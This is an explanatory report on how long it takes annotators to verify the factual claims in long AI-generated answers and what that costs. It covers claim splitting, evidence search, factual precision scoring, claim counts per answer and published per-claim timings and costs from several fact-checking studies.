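# What it costs people to verify the facts in long AI answers

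## What does it take to verify a long answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs of prose. Verifying such an answer means checking whether the available evidence supports each statement. A statement that evidence could show to be true or false is a *claim*, and long answers contain many of them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three commercial systems for short biographies and found that the average biography contained between 26 and 41 small facts, depending on the system. Each of those facts may need its own search. The people who do this checking are called *annotators*, a term for anyone paid to label text, from crowd workers to subject experts.

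### Preference labels and factuality labels

AI developers collect human labels both to train models and to measure how good they are. The best-known training method that uses these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model so that its answers got higher scores from the reward model. Contractors also rated the finished models' outputs to test them. When several people judge the same output, the developer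 has to merge their verdicts, by majority vote or some other rule, before training the reward model on them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) includes this step in the basic pipeline.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that hundreds of OpenAI contractors still do this kind of work. They read real users' prompts, summarise what each user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of candidate replies. One of their instruction guides includes accuracy as one of several criteria, along with helpfulness and a clear, natural and suitably warm style.

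A person who scores or compares whole answers is a *rater*. A *preference label* is the record of which of two answers a rater judged better. In the usual notation it has three parts: a prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and the standard training method (the Bradley–Terry model) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

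P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training increases this probability for the recorded pairs. The record doesn't include the reason for each choice, so an answer that lost because of a false date is recorded the same way as one that lost because of a clumsy opening.

The tone and order of a long factual answer are matters of preference, but its dates and names are right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, illustrates this difference with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can only say which one appeals more, and the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that labellers make preference judgments under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident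 answer that is wrong. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen. A rater with limited time to compare two answers full of factual statements can easily miss a single false one and judge by the quality of the writing instead.

A *factuality label* records how a single claim compares with the evidence. Coyne distinguishes annotators who provide evidence about a factual matter from annotators whose judgments matter because they represent the public. Providing evidence about facts typically requires knowledge or expertise, and disagreement between two annotators suggests that something may have gone wrong, whereas disagreement over which poem is better need not be a problem. Factuality labels give more information than preference labels, but many more are needed. Comparing two answers produces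 one preference label, while the same two answers might need dozens of factuality labels.

### One verdict on a mixed answer

An invented example shows what the extra labels buy. Suppose that a chatbot, on request, produces this biography of a botanist who never existed:

> Ilse Varnholt was a Danish botanist, born in Aarhus in 1891. She described eleven species of alpine moss and won her academy's gold medal in 1934. Two years later she moved to Oslo, where she ran the university herbarium until her death.

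An annotator splits the text into eleven claims and checks each one against a (likewise invented) reference work.

| Claim | Reference work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Varnholt was Danish | Agrees | Supported |
| Varnholt was a botanist | Agrees | Supported |
| Varnholt was born in Aarhus | Agrees | Supported |
| Varnholt was born in 1891 | Gives 1893 | Contradicted |
| Varnholt described eleven species of alpine moss | Agrees | Supported |
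| Varnholt won her academy's gold medal | Agrees | Supported |
| Varnholt won the medal in 1934 | Gives 1935 | Contradicted |
| Varnholt moved to Oslo | Agrees | Supported |
| Varnholt moved there in 1936 | Agrees | Supported |
| Varnholt ran the university herbarium in Oslo | Agrees | Supported |
| Varnholt ran it until her death | Has nothing on when she left | Not enough evidence |

If the annotator could give only one verdict on the whole answer, they would have to mark it "false", because two of the dates are wrong. A biography with every detail wrong would get the same verdict. Judging each sentence separately is no better in this case, because all three contain at least one detail that the reference work does not support. A strict rule would fail all three sentences, even though the reference work supports eight of the eleven claims.

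Min and colleagues check each *atomic fact*, a short sentence that carries one piece of information, rather than each full sentence. They decided against a "partly supported" label for sentences that mix supported and unsupported information, because its definition may be subjective and annotators may then disagree about when to use it.

### The steps, and where each cost arises

The table leaves out most of the labour. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) broke the work into stages in *Factcheck-Bench* and labelled ChatGPT answers at each stage, so their account is a useful guide to what annotators do.

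The annotator first reads the answer, and longer answers take more attention. In a preliminary trial, Wang and colleagues found that long responses required good reading comprehension and patience.

The next step is *decomposition*, or picking out the claims. The annotator splits sentences into atomic facts and sets aside whatever evidence cannot settle, such as opinions, questions and a chatbot's remarks about itself. This takes judgment more than research, because nobody has a firm rule for how small a claim should be. "Eleven species of alpine moss" could count as one claim or as three (the plants were mosses, they were alpine, there were eleven). A language model can draft the split, which saves typing, but a person still has to check the draft against the original and correct it. A claim that the annotator overlooks never gets checked, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced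 Claim Verification* (2026) notes that a poor split can introduce noise that makes later verdicts less accurate.

The annotator then makes each claim *self-contained*, so that a person could understand and check it without the surrounding text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) describes this rewriting as usually coming before the search for evidence. That order makes sense, since nobody can look up "two years later she moved to Oslo". The annotator has to read the context a second time, more closely, and the wording they choose can change the result. The table replaces "two years later" with "in 1936", which matches the reference work. An annotator who wrote "two years after winning the medal" would have had to mark the claim as contradicted, since the medal came in 1935.

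Searching for evidence is the first slow step. The annotator has to think of queries, open pages, find the relevant passage and discard unreliable sites. Wang and colleagues give the most popular brand of bottled water in Israel as an example of a fact that takes skill to find, and they add that annotators without domain knowledge may struggle to find valid evidence in fields such as genetics and astronomy. Claims with no evidence arguably take the longest, because the annotator has to decide when to give up, whereas the search for a well-documented claim ends at the first good source.

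Once evidence has been collected, someone has to judge it. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark whether each passage supported the claim, partly supported it, refuted it or was irrelevant. For instance, a passage that names Elon Musk as chief executive of SpaceX only partly supports the claim that he is its founder, chief executive and chief engineer. Their system generally supplied five passages per claim, so a single claim could require five judgments. When passages conflict, the annotator weighs the reliability of the sources and often searches for more. In the researchers' experience, collecting and judging evidence took more time and patience than any other part of the process.

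Recording the label is quick by comparison, especially in a tool with buttons. Most of the effort at this step goes into quality control. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label each item independently and then discuss their disagreements, with a third person helping on the harder cases. This at least doubles the labour on every claim.

Last, someone has to combine the labels into a result for the whole answer. The arithmetic takes little effort, but they first have to decide what to count. An OpenAI chart on the factuality of its models shows three measures: the share of claims that are incorrect, the share of answers with at least one major incorrect claim, and the number of correct claims per answer. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another.

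An *automatic checker*, a program built on a language model, follows much the same steps and can fail in its own ways. The 2024 survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* reports that splitting the text can distort its meaning, searches can miss relevant evidence, and judgments can change with the wording of the claim or the instructions.

### Why "supported" and "true" can differ

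A claim is *supported* when the annotator's assigned source backs it and *not supported* when the source doesn't, but papers differ in how they label the claims that lack support. Min and colleagues, who used English Wikipedia as their source, applied *not supported* both to claims that Wikipedia contradicted and to claims it did not cover. They had a separate label, *irrelevant*, for statements that had no bearing on the request or merely elaborated on an unsupported one. Wang and colleagues labelled claims as true, false or *not enough evidence*, and used the last when the search found nothing relevant or the evidence conflicted in ways they could not resolve. Three of the Varnholt claims are *not supported* under the first scheme, while the second labels two of them false and the other *not enough evidence*.

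All of these labels depend on the source. When "supported by Wikipedia" differs from "true", the most common reason is probably that Wikipedia doesn't mention the fact. Min and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's statement that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir about female genital mutilation. The claim counted as not supported because Wikipedia did not mention the book, but the book exists and Google Books lists it. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an audit of encyclopedia articles written by language models, found that the share of unverifiable claims rose as the subjects became more obscure, while the share of false claims stayed low. Counting every unverifiable claim as an error would have made the model look far less truthful than the evidence warrants.

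Wikipedia pages can also contradict each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who received the title of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dated the title's creation 23 years too early. Two annotators who checked the same claim against different pages could give it opposite labels, even if both followed their instructions.

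Sometimes the source is consistent enough but hard to interpret. Min and colleagues report that their annotators disagreed about whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of Wikipedia's article on Fischer included the word "inventor", but Fischer was known for the metal detector, an earlier invention that he had commercialised.

If annotators had been able to search the whole web, they would have found support for the Wardere claim. They would also have had more pages to read and more doubtful sites to rule out. A wider source therefore tends to make labels more accurate, but each claim takes longer to check.

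### Factual precision

The usual way to combine the labels is *factual precision*, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. For an answer y:

f(y) = (supported claims in y) / (all claims in y)

The Varnholt biography scores 8/11, or about 73%, but that figure depends on how the claims are worded and counted. It would be 7/11, or 64%, with the other rewording of "two years later", and 8/10 if the annotator dropped the unresolved claim from the count. To score a model as a whole, Min and colleagues average f(y) over all the prompts that the model answers, so refusals are left out. They also state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Equal weight is a strong assumption, because in a medical answer a wrong dose and a misspelt brand name would each count as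 one unsupported claim.

The formula also doesn't penalize omissions. A chatbot that wrote only "Ilse Varnholt was a Danish botanist" would score 2/2 for a nearly useless biography. Min and colleagues give a more realistic example, a short biography of Mary I of England with high factual precision that explains how Mary lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Omissions can also mislead. Professional fact-checkers who labelled chatbot answers by hand for Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. An annotator who checked such a rule against an official page for the nation it applies to might well mark it as supported.

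Measuring what an answer leaves out would require someone to list, for every question, what the answer should contain. Min and colleagues left this problem to later work. In the meantime, they recommend publishing factual precision alongside the share of prompts the model declined to answer and the average number of facts per answer, so that readers can tell when a model got its score by writing very little.

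## How many checkable claims does a long answer contain?

Min and colleagues' range of 26 to 41 atomic facts per biography comes from asking three systems about the same 183 people. InstructGPT's biographies averaged 111 words and 26.3 facts, and ChatGPT's averaged 155 words and 34.7 facts. PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, averaged 151 words and 40.8 facts. By our calculation, that is 22 to 27 facts per 100 words, or roughly one every four words.

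Some models' biographies contain far more facts than others. In a second set, covering 500 other people, GPT-4 averaged 60.8 facts per biography and a small open model, Alpaca 13B, averaged 16.6. Biographies written by people averaged 29.0. A language model split this set into facts without human revision, but that probably changed the counts only a little, because ChatGPT averaged 37.0 here and 34.7 in the first set. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, used a similar splitting method on 18 biographies by three models, including GPT-4o. Their annotators had 786 atomic facts to label, or about 44 per biography.

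### Counts for other kinds of answer

Biographies consist almost entirely of facts, which is why researchers like to test with them. Other answers mix facts with advice, opinion and explanation. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) measured the difference with an automatic checker that counts only claims that evidence could settle. In GPT-4's responses to 200 prompts of each type, biographies had 2.08 such claims per sentence, simple explanations for lay readers had 1.71, replies to prompts from everyday ChatGPT conversations had 0.92, and short stories had 0.03.

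The researchers then compared 16 models. The median answer contained 26 verifiable claims for biographies, 21 each for lay explanations and history questions, and 11 for the everyday prompts.

In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) applied the same extraction rule to thousands of answers on mixed topics. They found an average of 16 claims in answers of about 300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 20 in answers of about 370. Assuming a token is about three quarters of an English word, we calculate that both averages come to roughly 7 claims per 100 words. That is less than a third of the density in the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, because both the texts and the extraction rules differ.

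In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 170 answers that eleven models gave to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The answers averaged 11.3 claims each and ranged from 1 to 24. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and most of the rest were supplementary information.

Research reports run to thousands of words, so they contain many more claims. If reports are as dense as these shorter texts, we estimate that a 2,000-word report would contain about 140 claims at 7 per 100 words, or 440 to 540 at the density of the biographies.

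### How finely to split a sentence

Much of the variation in these counts comes from the rules for splitting text into claims. Min and colleagues cut each biography into sentences, then gave InstructGPT worked examples and had it break each sentence into independent facts. Human annotators split these facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

The worked examples help explain why the annotators merged facts so often. One splits a sentence about a football player's four teams into eight facts, because it lists each team twice, once with "during his professional career" and once without. Merging the duplicates would leave four facts.

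Another example, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, yields eight facts. Four of them describe the same event in growing detail: Collins joined the third group of astronauts, the group was selected, NASA selected it, and this happened in 1963. This overlap gives some errors more weight than others. If the sentence had put Collins in the wrong group, all four would be unsupported and it would score 4/8, whereas it would score 7/8 if only the year were wrong.

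It is also hard to say when to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, illustrate this with the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It divides naturally into one claim per state, but an annotator could also extract the claims that California has banned something and that California exists, which are true but not worth checking.

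Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose information. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. An annotator could verify the win and the reputation separately and still not know whether the win had strengthened the reputation.

*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of loss happens in 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers. SAFE is an automatic checker that splits an answer into individual facts and searches the web for each one (*ElementCheck*, 2026). Four annotators found that about 13% of the facts were incomplete, usually because a condition was missing. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted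 the fall in price without the condition.

When annotators restored the missing context in a larger set, 24.9% of the facts they rewrote received a different label. Far fewer facts were labeled as supported, and more were labeled as contradicted. Splitting an answer into facts carelessly can therefore make it look more accurate than it is.

Liu and colleagues' checker, VeriFact, repairs incomplete facts and adds links of time or cause that were missed when the answer was first split. It extracted 32.3 facts per answer, compared with 24.2 for Min and colleagues' method on the same answers. A third method, VERIFY, which produces longer facts, extracted 18.5 (or 15.8, according to a table caption in the same paper). The researchers chose these answers because they were hard to split, so the counts may differ less on ordinary text.

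### One sentence, several scores

A sentence in Min and colleagues' appendix shows how the rule affects the score as well as the count. A chatbot wrote that the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in various TV shows, and named three. Annotators checked eight atomic facts against Wikipedia.

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on various television shows | Supported |
| Garcia was on *ASAP* | Supported |
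| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| Garcia was on *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

If all eight facts count, the sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. An annotator might instead count one claim per named show, since a reader mainly wants to know which shows Garcia was in. That leaves three claims and a score of 1/3, or 33%. Treating the whole sentence as a single claim would give a score of zero. Dropping the two irrelevant facts from the original eight would give 4/6, or 67%. We calculated all four scores from the published labels. The chatbot's errors are the same in each case. The finest split gives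 a higher score than the coarser ones partly because background about *ASAP*, the one named show that Wikipedia confirmed, earns two extra points.

Min and colleagues' published scores also include irrelevant facts in the total, which lowers each model's score. Without them, factual precision would rise from 42.5% to about 49% for InstructGPT, from 58.3% to about 65% for ChatGPT, and from 71.5% to about 85% for PerplexityAI (our calculation from the average share of each label). PerplexityAI gains the most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

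### Which sentences to keep

In VeriScore, Song and colleagues' checker, each claim must describe one event or state, together with the details that identify it. The checker skips advice, fiction and opinion. This rule makes its claims longer than Min and colleagues' atomic facts. A sample of VeriScore claims from lay explanations averaged 12 words per claim, while a sample of the atomic facts averaged 7.

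Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, is also selective. It first removes content that evidence could not prove or disprove. For example, one answer said that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, and Claimify kept the number but dropped "mind blowing". Claimify then discards any sentence with two possible meanings that the context doesn't resolve, and splits the remaining sentences into self-contained claims.

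The two researchers ran four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same language model for each method. The fourth method, DnD, splits and rewrites each sentence in one step.

| Method | Total claims | Claims per answer (our own calculation) | Sentences that yielded a claim | Claims per such sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 29,036 | 73 | 96.5% | 4.64 |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 61 | 98.7% | 3.78 |
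| Claimify | 12,533 | 32 | 58.3% | 3.31 |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 19 | 40.4% | 2.85 |

DnD produced 3.9 times as many claims as VeriScore from the same text. It found claims in 2.4 times as many sentences and extracted 1.6 times as many claims from each (our own calculation; see the last two columns). So the choice of which sentences to keep affected the total more than how finely they were split.

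Three annotators judged that 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim. DnD and SAFE extracted claims from nearly all of those sentences, but also from more than 90% of the rest. VeriScore extracted claims from almost none of the rest, but it missed about a third of the sentences that did contain a claim. Claimify matched the annotators most closely, extracting claims from 94% of the sentences that contained one and 12% of those that didn't. The test probably overstates Claimify's accuracy somewhat, because Claimify's designers ran it and left out the sentences that Claimify had discarded as ambiguous.

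In an earlier test by Song and colleagues, three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of comparisons. They complained that SAFE extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims. But the annotators were judging which list looked better, and omissions are easy to overlook in a tidy list. The test did not measure how many checkable sentences each method had skipped.

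*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore to score long answers, with GPT-5 doing the extraction and checking. Comparisons between its results and older ones based on atomic facts need to account for the difference in rules.

Changing the scoring method seems to affect models' rankings less than their scores. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rescored the biographies from Min and colleagues' larger set, using a different splitter and a different model to judge the facts. GPT-4 scored 50.1%, down from 73.1% and 59.9% under the two original versions of the automatic checker. Yet across ten models, the correlation between the new and old scores was above 0.99. Because Lage and Ostermann changed both parts at once, it is unclear how much of GPT-4's drop came from the splitting.

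### Precision falls as answers get longer

A longer answer has more claims to check, and each claim is also slightly more likely to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, keeping the rest of the request the same. Their automatic checker compared each atomic fact with a Wikipedia page, then searched Google for any fact the page did not support. Factual precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. It fell less for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

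Earlier sentences also tend to be more accurate. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the first sentence of a biography had a precision of 97.1%, the second 92.0% and the later text about 91%. Min and colleagues had found the same pattern in all three of their systems and suggested two causes. Early sentences tend to cover nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and an early mistake may lead to later ones.

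Zhao and colleagues tested the second explanation by putting an error in the first sentence of a biography, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and having GPT-4o write the rest. The rest was about as accurate as it was after an unaltered opening (91.2% compared with 90.8%). In unaltered biographies, an unsupported fact made the next fact slightly more likely to be unsupported, but had no lasting effect on the facts after that.

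In a test with GPT-4o, the amount of preceding text had little effect on precision. The model wrote a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on their early life, which varied from about 100 to 400 words. The precision of the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The researchers favor the explanation that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. They compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words divided equally between two. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic at a time and 88.3% with two, and other pairs of topics gave similar gains. In 100 words on the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o correctly dated Kakru's time as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from 2010. The 200-word version gave more detail about the judge's career but got the year wrong, giving 2009. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can inspect what GPT-4o has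 learned, but it fits this explanation better than the other two.

### The expected number of errors

The expected number of unsupported claims in an answer is the number of claims multiplied by the share that are unsupported:

expected unsupported claims = n × (1 − p)

Here n is the number of claims and p is the factual precision. Zhao and colleagues give precision at each length, and the biographies in Min and colleagues' study suggest a density of about 25 atomic facts per 100 words. We combined the two to calculate the figures in the table, assuming that GPT-4o's biographies are equally dense at every length.

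| Length of biography | Atomic facts | Factual precision | Expected unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 25 | 94.5% | 1.4 |
| 200 words | 50 | 92.2% | 3.9 |
| 500 words | 125 | 90.5% | 11.9 |

A text five times as long has more than eight times as many errors, whatever the density of claims, as long as that density is the same at every length. The number of errors depends on the rule for splitting text into claims. With only 7 claims per 100 words and the same precision, a 500-word biography would have about three unsupported claims instead of twelve. At 25 facts per 100 words, the non-biographical descriptions would have about 0.5 unsupported facts at 100 words and 3.9 at 500.

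The checker's mistakes add uncertainty. Its labels differed from the majority human label on about 11% of the 786 facts that people labelled, which is more than the share of facts it marked as unsupported at any length in the table. If its mistakes are equally common at every length, the decline in precision is still real. But longer biographies probably include more obscure details, and the checker may have failed to find evidence for some of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table is a better guide to how errors grow with length than to how often current models make them.

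Accuracy also varies widely between subjects, which an average doesn't show. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the most widely covered people to 16% for the most obscure. At 34.7 facts per biography, about 7 facts would lack support in the first case and about 29 in the second. This is our own calculation, which assumes equally long biographies and counts irrelevant facts as lacking support.

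Many of these unsupported claims may still be true. When Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against search results, 55% were supported, only 2.8% were contradicted, and nearly all the rest could not be settled. For the Japanese answers, Niwa and colleagues report that evidence refuted 21% of the claims it could settle, though the questions all came from misleading posts and may have been harder than usual. By our calculation, an average answer had about 1.5 refuted claims and 3.3 for which the annotators could not find enough evidence. Most of the refuted claims were side details, but some were in the direct reply to the question. If no answer had more than one refuted claim in its direct reply, about two answers in five would have one there.

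## How long does it take a person to check one claim, and what does it cost?

Published figures range from about ten seconds per claim to roughly ten minutes. Annotators are fastest when the claims are short and they already have a page that contains the answer. They are slowest when they have to find the evidence themselves. Costs vary even more, from around 12 cents per claim to several dollars, because projects also differ in hourly pay and in how many people label each claim. These factors multiply:

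cost per answer = n × t × w × k

Here n is the number of claims in the answer, t is the time one annotator spends on each claim, w is the price of an hour's work, and k is the number of annotators who label each claim. Papers rarely report all four, so we calculated many of the figures below ourselves and marked the ones we did.

### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, and labeling each biography cost $4. If the whole $4 paid for one annotator's time, we calculate that a biography took 10 minutes at $25 an hour or 16 minutes at $15. At 26 to 41 atomic facts per biography, that is 14 to 37 seconds and 10 to 15 cents per fact. A more typical time is about 21 seconds per fact, for a biography of average length and pay of $20 an hour. Checking was faster if some of the $4 went to the people who revised the list of facts.

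The researchers recruited experienced annotators on Upwork, a site for freelancers. All of them listed fact-checking among their skills and took a two-hour qualification test. The setup of the task also helped them reach 21 seconds per fact. They started from a finished list of facts, and each task contained three biographies of the same person, one from each system. An annotator could therefore read one Wikipedia article and check about 100 facts against it, many of them presumably repeated across the biographies. Between 10% and 16% of the facts, depending on the system, were irrelevant and needed no check (our calculation).

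Using Wikipedia as the only source probably saved the most time, because annotators knew when to stop searching. If the article on an actor didn't mention a film, the annotator could mark the role as not supported and move on. When Min and colleagues later searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, they found support for only three, so a wider search would have changed few labels, at least for biographies.

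Stopping early causes some mistakes. One annotator rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms it in the article on *Românul*, but not in the one on Arbore.

### Three minutes with the pages already collected

Niwa and colleagues published unusually complete figures for JSFactCheckBench, the dataset they built from the Japanese answers. They hired a professional annotation company, and three of its annotators each labelled all 1,952 claims. The 5,856 judgments took 294 hours, or about three minutes each. The contract cost 2.3 million yen (about $14,600), or about $2.50 per judgment and $7.50 per claim.

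By our calculation, one annotator needed about 34 minutes to check an average answer of 11.3 claims, at a cost of $28. With all three annotators, the same answer took about an hour and 40 minutes of labour and cost $85.

The annotators didn't have to search for evidence or judge whether a website was reliable. A language model had split the answers into claims and written a search query for each one. The researchers ran the queries and kept only results from approved websites, such as those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. The annotators then opened up to ten pages per claim in a fixed order and stopped as soon as they could decide. They cited only 667 of the 10,011 pages collected for them.

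This took much longer than 21 seconds per fact partly because each claim came with its own set of pages, whereas one Wikipedia article served for about 100 facts. The annotators also recorded more, rating how important each claim was to the question, copying the link and the relevant passage, and marking the exact words that were wrong in any refuted claim. The published totals don't separate this record-keeping from the checking.

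### When annotators have to search for themselves

The slowest timings come from a preliminary trial by Wang and colleagues, in which annotators did everything by hand and typed their results into a structured text file. A 120-word answer with about five bullet points took about 90 minutes. A 400-word answer with ten bullet points took more than four hours, especially when the annotator didn't know the subject well. The researchers give the example of a question about which details of the 2021 Capitol riot are public.

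Assuming about 7 claims per 100 words, we calculate that each claim took roughly 11 minutes in the shorter answer and at least 9 in the longer one. Besides verifying claims, the annotators used this time to split the text, correct the false claims and rewrite the answer.

Wang and colleagues then built an annotation tool that drafted the claims, retrieved evidence for each, and let annotators click buttons instead of typing. They also kept the work in-house, using ten annotators familiar with fact-checking, from master's students to professors. With the tool, an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes. The finished dataset has 678 claims in 94 answers, so we estimate two to four minutes per claim, less than half the time in the trial. The tool removed the typing, the splitting of answers into claims, and much of the searching, but the timings don't show which of these saved the most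 time.

The passages retrieved in advance were enough to settle 439 of the 661 claims worth checking, and annotators had to search by hand for the other 222. About 48% of the false claims needed a manual search, compared with 26% of the true ones (our calculation). This makes sense, since few web pages discuss an event that never happened. Collecting evidence in advance therefore saves less time on false claims, which are the ones annotators most need to catch.

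### Timings from other datasets

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) reports the fastest rate, finding that people could label roughly 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. The task was about as easy as fact-checking gets, because the answers averaged only 97 characters and each question came with a Wikipedia page known to contain the answer. A simple program cut each answer at punctuation marks and common short words, so a "claim" was a phrase of about five tokens. Once annotators had found the right answer on the page, they could label all the phrases in a reply almost at once.

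Specialists took much longer. In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), people from 32 fields wrote questions about their own work and then judged AI systems' answers. Each participant had formal education in the field and at least three years' experience. On average, they spent 13.8 minutes on an answer containing 5.8 claims, or 2.4 minutes per claim. At the basic rate of $15 an hour, that costs about $3.46 per answer and 60 cents per claim (our calculations, excluding bonuses).

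These claims were whole sentences, because the researchers decided that splitting them further would cost considerably more. If each sentence held 1.7 verifiable claims, the rate that VeriScore found in simple explanations for lay readers, the time would be about 1.4 minutes per claim. But the experts had several tasks for each sentence. They judged whether it was correct, relevant and in need of a citation, whether the linked evidence supported it, and whether the source was reliable, and then they edited it.

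*AVeriTeC* (2023) is a dataset of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. The crowd workers for it cost €40,835, or about €9 per claim (our calculation). One worker rewrote each claim to be self-contained, another broke it into questions and searched the open web for answers, and a third judged whether the evidence was sufficient. The claims came from politicians, social media posts and news articles, so they are probably harder to check than a typical sentence from a chatbot.

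The table puts these figures side by side. Times are for one annotator, and "calc." marks our own calculations.

| Study | What annotators checked | Evidence supplied | Annotators per claim | Time per claim | Cost per claim | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentan and colleagues | Phrases in very short answers | One Wikipedia page that contains the answer | One or two | 10 seconds (calc.) | – | – |
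| Min and colleagues | Atomic facts in biographies | Wikipedia only | One freelancer; two for 10% of the data | 14–37 seconds (calc.) | $0.10–0.15 (calc.) | $4 |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Sentences in answers to specialist questions | Links or passages cited in the answer | One expert | 2.4 minutes (calc.) | $0.60 (calc.) | $3.46 (calc.) |
| Wang and colleagues, with tool | Claims in ChatGPT answers | About five passages, then own search | Two in-house, sometimes a third | 2–4 minutes (calc.) | – | – |
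| Niwa and colleagues | Claims in answers about misleading posts | Up to ten web pages | Three professionals | 3 minutes | $7.50 ($2.50 per annotator) | $85 (calc.) |
| Wang and colleagues, trial | Claims in ChatGPT answers | None | – | 9–11 minutes (calc.) | – | – |
| *AVeriTeC* | Claims from public debate | None; open web | At least three crowd workers | – | €9 (calc.) | Does not apply |

None of these timings comes from a newsroom, where a check probably takes longer. The AVeriTeC annotators recorded how the original fact-checkers had investigated each claim. In nearly 30% of cases the fact-checkers had consulted an expert, which annotators who work from web pages can't do.

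Preference labels take less time per answer. In *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering, contractors took about 10 minutes to compare two answers. At three minutes per claim, that would be enough time to check three or four claims across both answers.

### Why some claims take so much longer

Searching takes time partly because the words of the claim are often poor search terms, and finding the right question can be the hardest part of the job. The AVeriTeC researchers examined 20 claims and found that Google results for the claim and for machine-written questions contained useful evidence for only 9. Searching with the questions human annotators had written would have turned up the right evidence for 16.

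Not everyone can check claims on unfamiliar subjects. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FELM*, collected ChatGPT answers on topics from world history to mathematics and asked annotators to find their own evidence. After several trials, some with crowd workers, they concluded that it was very hard to get good labels that way and used six experts, including some of the researchers. The work is slow even for people who know the subject. In *FactReview* (2026), ten postgraduate students reviewed scientific papers from their own research areas and took 95.6 minutes per paper without machine help. Malaviya and colleagues' experts called just over half of the claims "definitely correct", and the researchers suggest that it may be hard to become that confident in a short time.

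A claim that something never happened can keep an annotator searching indefinitely. The AVeriTeC guidelines discuss the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. An annotator who finds no earlier curfew still can't rule one out, because the records might not be online, so the guidelines call for *not enough evidence*. Another example is a false report that the Reserve Bank of India had banned its 2,000-rupee notes. The bank had neither announced a ban nor denied announcing one, so the annotator had to find the website where the bank announces currency changes and search it for the ban.

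Quotations can take even more work to check. To show that someone never said something, AVeriTeC's annotators should search for the quotation and any paraphrase of it. They should also confirm that other quotations from the same person are easy to find, look for what the person has said on the topic and, if possible, establish that nobody else said it either.

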